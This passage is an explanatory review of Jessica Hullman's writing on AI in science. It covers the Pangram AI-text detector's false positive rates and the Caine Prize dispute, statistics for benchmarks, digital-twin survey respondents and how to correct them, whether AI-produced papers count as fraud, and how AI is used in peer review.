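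Commenters disputed the assumptions. One drafts with AI by giving it samples of his earlier writing. He said Pangram hadn't flagged the results, and he suspected it mostly catches type B papers. If it flagged only half of type C papers, 80% of flagged papers would be type B and rejection would be clearly right. Another commenter would reject type C papers too unless the authors disclosed how they had used AI. A third cared only whether a paper was good. Gelman replied that a chatbot's readable review article might obscure its sources, much as plagiarism does, and that a reference to the original would be better.

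Hullman acknowledged that her numbers were guesses and that the model leaves out incentives. Authors may spend their effort removing dashes and other signs of AI writing, which doesn't improve the research. If writing with AI turned out to be good for science, detection could slow it down. For now, she thought the flood of poor papers was the bigger threat.

### Pangram's error rates

For a short-story prize, who wrote the words matters in itself, so Pangram's false positive rate is central. In mid-November 2026, Hullman reviewed the evidence after several writers of colour faced accusations based on Pangram's results. The company aims for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, counting a human-written document as a false positive if Pangram marks any segment of it as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In exchange, it accepts a false negative rate about 40 times higher. A developer can make this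 trade-off by setting a cautious threshold.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial writing and automated detection*, found that an earlier version of Pangram had false positive and false negative rates near zero. In summer 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram on 495 human passages, split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and it flagged none as AI. It caught all 297 AI passages written from basic prompts but missed 30 of 297 when the prompt asked for a particular author's style. That October, Karr and colleagues tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, checked responses that students had written before ChatGPT's release.

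| Test | Human-written texts | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, student essays | 25,996 | 0 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Pangram, students with English as a second language | 15,420 | 0 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 1 in 165 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Reagle | 278 | 0 | 1 in 90 |

The last column gives the false positive rate at which a random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one flagged text. The outside tests are consistent with Pangram's figure but are too small to confirm it. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 stories and Pangram flags all of them. It would also flag about one human-written story if its false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, or about 60 if the rate were 1 in 165.

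### The critics and Hullman's replies

The dispute grew in October, when an article by Vauhini Vara in *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. On 19 October the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objected that Pangram's case studies each reported only one kind of error, since a program that calls everything human-written has no false positives. She was also suspicious of the result of zero false positives in 25,996 essays, because perfect results often mean that test data has leaked into training data. Her larger complaint was that such software gives racism "a veneer of objectivity" and that Black authors face impossible demands to prove themselves.

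Hullman replied that Bender was ignoring, or didn't know, that developers can reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives. This tradeoff explains how a false positive rate near zero can be real, but it doesn't rule out leaked data, and the outside tests are better evidence on that point. Epoch AI's results also show that Pangram doesn't avoid false positives by calling everything human.

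Concern about how detectors treat people writing in a second language goes back to a 2023 study by James Zou and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still cited a test of that size in August. Hullman replied that the sample was very small and that the test did not include Pangram, whose own tests found false positive rates for such writers close to its overall rate. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth welcomed the progress but wanted more evidence, and suspected that detectors might be more likely to flag other groups of writers that no one had noticed.

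Hullman knew of no audit of writers of colour with confirmed authorship. Vara had run 25 earlier Caine Prize winners through Pangram, and all were rated human-written. In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, Chakrabarty (2026) checked books by African authors, 97 from Zimbabwe and 90 from other countries. By Hullman's account, Pangram rated only one of them at least 1% AI. He also found that Pangram rated two stories Kundizeza had published before ChatGPT as entirely human. These results are good evidence against a general bias, though they can't establish who wrote "The Blue Fighter".

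Kundizeza denied using AI. The Caine Prize announced on 11 November that its review had ended and the award stood. The review included interviews with him and an analysis of metadata from his drafts, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). Hullman noted that neither the Caine Prize nor the Commonwealth prize, which had investigated a similar case, had published its evidence, and suggested that both had an incentive to protect their reputations. Still, drafts are the kind of extra information that she wrote in 2024 a decision-maker should use alongside a prediction. The trustees could consider the drafts, but outsiders have to rely on the trustees' account of them.

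### Texts unlike the audited ones

Hullman accepts that an audited rate holds only for texts like those in the audit, and that it may fail on human writing designed to sound like AI. Whole-document tests also don't show how well Pangram identifies the source of a short passage. A commenter reported that Pangram had flagged the mathematical section of her June post, and such tests can't settle whether the flag was correct. Many people also misread the percentage Pangram displays, as deBoer complained in July in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. "100% AI" means that Pangram attributes all of the text to AI, not that it is 100% confident.

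Testers often use text from before ChatGPT because they can be sure a person wrote it. People who have since read a great deal of AI text may write more like it, and Requarth pointed out that nobody knows exactly how Pangram performs on their writing. When Karr and colleagues tested abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9%, but they couldn't tell how many flags were mistakes because they didn't know whether a person or AI had written each abstract. Hullman answers that a shift in how people write makes the estimates less certain but not meaningless.

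How much certainty is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a prize's trustees thought that punishing an honest writer was 99 times as bad as letting an AI-written story win, her formula would require them to be 99% certain that a story was AI-written before acting. In the example of 10,000 stories, a flag from a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would just provide that certainty. At a rate of 1 in 165, a flagged story would have only about a 63% chance of being AI-written, and the trustees would need other evidence, such as the author's drafts.

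## Language models as evidence: benchmarks, simulated respondents and automated research

An audit of a detector applies only to texts like those the auditors tested. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare language models, have the same limitation. Researchers disagree about whether stricter statistical reporting would help, and Hullman discussed this disagreement in her post of 11 July 2025, *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*.

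### Error bars on benchmark scores

Her post recommended an introduction to the subject by the statistician Weijie Su. Su doubts that anyone will find simple rules describing how language models work, and thinks researchers should study the models as complex systems. He particularly wants better statistics for evaluation, because he fears a crisis like the one in social science, where many published findings failed to replicate. Hullman noticed that some of the problems on his list exist only because companies own the models, such as how to stop rivals from training smaller models on a developer's outputs. She would rather work on measuring uncertainty than on "how to resist sharing knowledge".

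The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht had taken the opposite side. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a long checklist, which since 2023 has asked whether they reported error bars. Recht called such requirements "a weird obsession with statistics". Hullman asked her readers why some researchers felt this way.

One commenter replied that error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions but miss the larger errors, which are usually systematic. He had tried several models from the top of a coding leaderboard and found that the rankings didn't match his experience, because his programming language, tools and prompts differed from the benchmark's.

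A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 80%, with a margin of sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. With 100,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.25 points. If the model would get only 70% right on a company's own tasks, the score is 10 points too high for that company in both cases, but the narrower margin makes it look more trustworthy.

Hullman agreed that statistics can give a false appearance of rigour, and she didn't want significance tests. She complained that authors test a method in a few settings and then write as if it should replace everything before it. Machine learning has some protection because later researchers usually rerun the method, but she didn't see why this should excuse authors from supporting their claims. She asked what would tone down the hype if better reporting of uncertainty was not the answer.

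Gelman thought Su and Recht differed more in their wording than in their views. Su's title asks whether language models "need" statistical foundations, while his abstract says they would benefit from them. Gelman accepted the weaker claim. The models already work, and he expected them to keep succeeding even without further systematic research. But their developers had drawn on decades of work in statistics, linguistics and other fields, so new statistical ideas would probably help too.

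Gelman also sympathised with Recht's dislike of rules. He values preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, but wouldn't make it compulsory. He called the NeurIPS checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape" and mocked its advice on when authors may describe an error bar as a 96% confidence interval, asking why it didn't say 95.4%. But he disagreed with Recht's claim that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules". He argued that a bad checklist is evidence of a bad committee, though he admitted that rigid textbooks encourage Recht's view.

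This addresses the word "need" but not Hullman's question about hype, which she partly answered in *Show me science*, a spring 2026 post. Machine-learning papers often fill the main text with scores and never give an example of the task. She asks researchers to show examples, along with their prompts, the cases where the model failed and the simple methods it should beat. Readers who see the test questions can judge whether the questions resemble their own work, which error bars don't help them do.

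### Digital twins

Systematic error matters even more when a language model answers in place of people. Simulation is attractive because surveys are expensive. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests trying out questions on simulated respondents first. Marlar and Ritter announced in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the polling company Gallup is testing simulated answers with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers.

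Hullman taught a graduate seminar on such methods in early 2026. In the second half of the year she reviewed the evidence on digital twins, which are models given enough information about a particular person to predict that person's answers. Early papers had reported that twins matched people's answers more than 80% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Her post *Digital twins version 2.0* described two tests with less favorable results.

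Pew Research gave Claude Opus 4.6 people's demographic details and their answers to surveys from 2025, then compared its predictions with what the same people said in later surveys. For each of 300 questions, Pew measured the gap between the predicted and actual shares choosing each answer, then averaged those gaps. The average error was 12 percentage points, and 28% of the questions had errors above 15 points. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a 12-point error would mean predicting 62% against 38%.

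The errors had patterns. The twins gave less varied answers than people did, never chose some options, and got more factual questions right than the people they represented. Their answers also reflected stereotypes, such as the prediction that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the true figure was 43%. Pew stressed that it was hard to know in advance which questions the twins would answer badly, so a pollster can't simply avoid those questions.

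In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models didn't help. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, it makes sense that a model would do best on questions where it has seen many published polls, which is also where a pollster has least use for a simulation.

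### Predicting averages and telling people apart

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The twins came from a data set of over 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) described in *Database Report*. For each outcome, Peng, Gui and colleagues tested whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.08 for base models, 0.15 for models given only demographic facts and 0.20 for full twins. At a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers explain about 4% of the variation between people.

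Hullman especially liked this way of measuring accuracy, because some early studies had used a measure on which a model can score well without any information about individuals. In the invented example below, three people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, with each twin's prediction in brackets.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is family important to you? | 7 (6) | 6 (7) | 5 (6) | 0 |
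| Do you enjoy cooking? | 5 (4) | 3 (4) | 4 (5) | 0 |
| Would you eat insects? | 1 (2) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 0 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |

Every prediction is within one point of the real answer, and each person's answers correlate almost perfectly with their twin's. The twins look this accurate only because nearly everyone values family more than eating insects. They wouldn't help a company find customers for cricket flour, because they rate Ana and Cleo as equally willing to eat insects, when Ana is the least willing of the three and Cleo the most.

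More information about a person doesn't always help, either. DAPLab, the Columbia research group behind the data set, reports that more detailed descriptions made the simulated answers more progressive.

Hullman still doesn't reject the method. Models are improving, and she cites research that predicted opinions better from a model's internal representations than from its written answers. She doubts that progress will remove the problem entirely, because people change in ways that even they can't foresee. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used thousands of facts about people to try to predict how their lives would turn out. The best model explained only about 20% of the variation in the most predictable outcomes.

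### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Researchers often defend using simulated respondents by showing that their answers are close to human ones. Hullman considers this inadequate when the aim is to learn about people. Her seminar's reading list contrasts this approach with statistical methods that use some human answers to correct the simulated ones. The list includes *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2025 paper on the topic that she wrote with Broska, Sun and Shaw.

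The basic idea is simple. Suppose a pollster has twins of 10,000 people, and 70% of the twins answer yes to a question. The sampling error is under one point, but it says nothing about whether the twins are right. The pollster therefore puts the question to 500 of the 10,000 people, chosen at random. Of these, 58% say yes, compared with 71% of their twins. One correction is

corrected share = human share in the sample + w × (twins' share overall − twins' share in the sample)

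With w = 1, this gives 58 + (70 − 71) = 57%. The twins' bias of about 13 points cancels out because it affects both their figures. The pollster has used the twins only to adjust for the 500 people being slightly more inclined to say yes than the rest.

The weight w should be small if the twins are poor at telling people apart. With the best weight and a very large number of twins, n human answers are as precise as n / (1 − r²) would be without twins, where r is the correlation between people and their twins on that question. If r were 0.8, 500 human answers would be as precise as about 1,390 without twins. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20, which would make 500 answers only as precise as about 521. The correction makes simulated answers safe to use, but twins of this quality would save the pollster only about 21 interviews.

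It also requires human answers to the same question from the population of interest, so a researcher who simulates people because they are impossible to reach can't correct the results this way.

### Whether a prompted paper is fraud

A language model can also design a study, analyse the data and write the paper. In *I have seen the future of science* (20 April 2026), Gelman discussed research by Reese Richardson and colleagues on paper mills, which sell fake scientific papers. The annual number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific articles in general. Gelman had long said that well-intentioned bad work was a bigger problem than fraud, but he was less sure now that writing a paper takes almost no effort. He wrote that "typing some prompts into a chatbot and producing a paper is fraud", just as it would be to publish passages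 from Wikipedia as new research. The author need not invent data or be a villain, and might just be a nervous applicant to a PhD programme.

In *Fraud and the false optimism of AI for science*, posted two days later, Hullman (2026) tested this against a less obvious case. A researcher gives a model a question in their own field. The model designs an experiment, which the researcher reviews and adjusts slightly. The model then collects the data, analyses them and writes the paper. The researcher reads everything, changes a few things and credits the AI.

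The best argument Hullman could find for working this way is that scientists should make the most of available technology. Statistics gained a great deal when computers could fit models that had been intractable, and a brilliant researcher who refused to use a calculator might deprive the world of useful discoveries. A commenter added that graduate students already do the same tasks under a senior researcher, who takes the most prominent place on the paper and credits the student. Hullman thought this was a good analogy, but it is incomplete because the student becomes a scientist in the process. She complains in the same post that enthusiasts for automation overlook this "people production".

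She also saw ways the arrangement might be dishonest. The researcher has handed over decisions that call for expert judgement, and may be tempted to use methods they don't understand. The main ideas may not be theirs either, although scientists have always recombined other people's ideas and nobody has worked out how much of this is acceptable. She concluded that the researcher's attitude matters most. AI can help people who are already fussy about what they publish, but it can also help people obsessed with metrics fool themselves and others.

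Gelman replied, more mildly than in his original remark, that textbooks and statistical software are also attempts to automate parts of science, and that from that perspective a chatbot is one more tool. He added that someone could just as well program it to imitate the worst psychology papers of 2010 to 2015. Another commenter thought Gelman had only meant people who fill an article with text regardless of its content, and such people would fail Hullman's test too.

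Hullman says that to pass it, an author needs not only good intentions but also enough knowledge to check everything the AI does, and checking takes time. Around the start of June 2026, she described hearing prominent researchers give talks with slides that AI had obviously made, as if they didn't quite believe what they were presenting. She finds she has to reconstruct each small decision the AI made before she can stand behind a result, so AI does save time, but less than it first seems to.

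### Checks and limits in peer review

Journals and conferences cannot observe an author's attitude, so they need other ways to decide which papers deserve attention. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days, but by June 2026 it was receiving that many in 19. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, posted on 24 June, Hullman (2026) described a "review death spiral" in which there are too many papers for careful review, so decisions become more random, which encourages authors to submit poor papers in the hope of getting lucky.

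She accepts that AI can help, but separates checks for basic integrity from checks that are supposed to measure quality. Few people object to a program that looks for plagiarism, invented references or missing data. Using statistical significance, preregistration and robustness to judge quality is more controversial, because good papers can lack them and authors can learn to produce them without thinking any harder.

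Hullman wants developers to specify the decision problem for each check. If a tool flags results that aren't statistically significant, its developers should say what unknown fact they care about, such as whether the paper has the direction of an effect right or how large the effect is relative to the noise. They should also say how they think significance relates to that fact, what an editor might do with the flag and how bad each mistake would be. People could then dispute these specific assumptions, though stating them wouldn't prove that the tool works.

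In early 2026, Hullman had asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to reproduce one of her own studies and repeat the analysis with different reasonable choices. It did this far faster than she could have, but it reported the percentage of versions with significant results as if the versions were a random sample. They were just a list of choices, so the percentage had no clear meaning. A conference that automated this check could repeat the mistake across thousands of papers.

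By late 2026 Hullman was also arguing for limits on reviewers' use of AI. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it, and about half of the reviews of her own submissions appeared to be mostly AI-written. Careful authors already check their papers with AI before submitting. A reviewer who pastes in more AI feedback therefore mostly tells them what they could have found out themselves, and an editor could get the same feedback without a reviewer.

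Hullman wants conferences to run tested AI tools themselves to check proofs and calculations, try to reproduce the main results and trace claims to their evidence. Conferences could reject papers without review for some failures. Anything debatable would go to human reviewers, who would concentrate on novelty and importance. Conferences could also provide a language model for questions about a paper, and keep a record so that editors could see which points came from the reviewer. She acknowledges that if all the reviewers see the same summary, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

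Such limits are hard to enforce. ICML, a third machine-learning conference, rejected about 500 papers in March 2026 after catching a similar number of reviewers breaking its ban on AI, according to *AI's latest casualty*. The conference also randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban and others to a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores or final decisions between the two groups. But 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment shows the effect of announcing a ban better than the effect of reviewing without AI.

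Some researchers would go much further than Hullman. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. If that holds generally, insisting on human reviewers means giving authors slower and worse feedback. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objected that ChatGPT did some of the judging and may favour reviews that resemble its own, and that the former editors who also judged the reviews hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. He found no realistic study of what happens when authors have to answer every point in an AI review.

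Even excellent AI reviews could become worse once authors start tailoring papers to them. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a paper for ICML 2026, reports that AI reviewers agree with one another too much and that authors can raise a paper's score by having a language model rewrite it. Hullman expects authors to game any automated check, including her centralised ones, which is one reason she would leave the final judgement to people.

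### People who answer for results

In autumn 2026, after AI had produced and verified new mathematical results, Hullman asked in *Science is not naturally aligned* whether science needs people. The case that it doesn't is strongest in mathematics. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, and others can use the result before anyone understands it. If understanding is optional, mathematicians who insist on it can seem to be just protecting their profession.

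Hullman's answer starts from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that scientists reach objective knowledge by criticising one another's claims and changing their minds. Someone therefore has to be able to defend a result and have something to lose if it is wrong. AI agents usually have no lasting memory that would let them honour a commitment, and no reputation at stake. Hullman also borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's thought experiment about a community whose members form true beliefs by reliable methods but can't give reasons for any of them. Brandom concludes that they don't have knowledge, because they lack even the idea of reliability.

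The comparison fits computer-checked proofs badly, because mathematicians know why a proof checker is reliable. Hullman concedes that verification gives them a kind of reason to believe the result. Developers may also give agents better memories. Her argument is more convincing for research where scientists must first agree on what to measure and what counts as good evidence. She warns that people who stop working through results themselves may eventually lose the ability to judge what AI produces, although she doesn't think this has happened yet.

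People also have to decide which results are worth having. In a summer 2026 post, *What stories should we tell about science now?*, Hullman quoted the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that if scientific progress means only more power to predict and control the world, a pathogen that targets one group of people would count as progress. Douglas thinks society must help judge what progress is, and Hullman wants institutions independent of the AI companies to take part.
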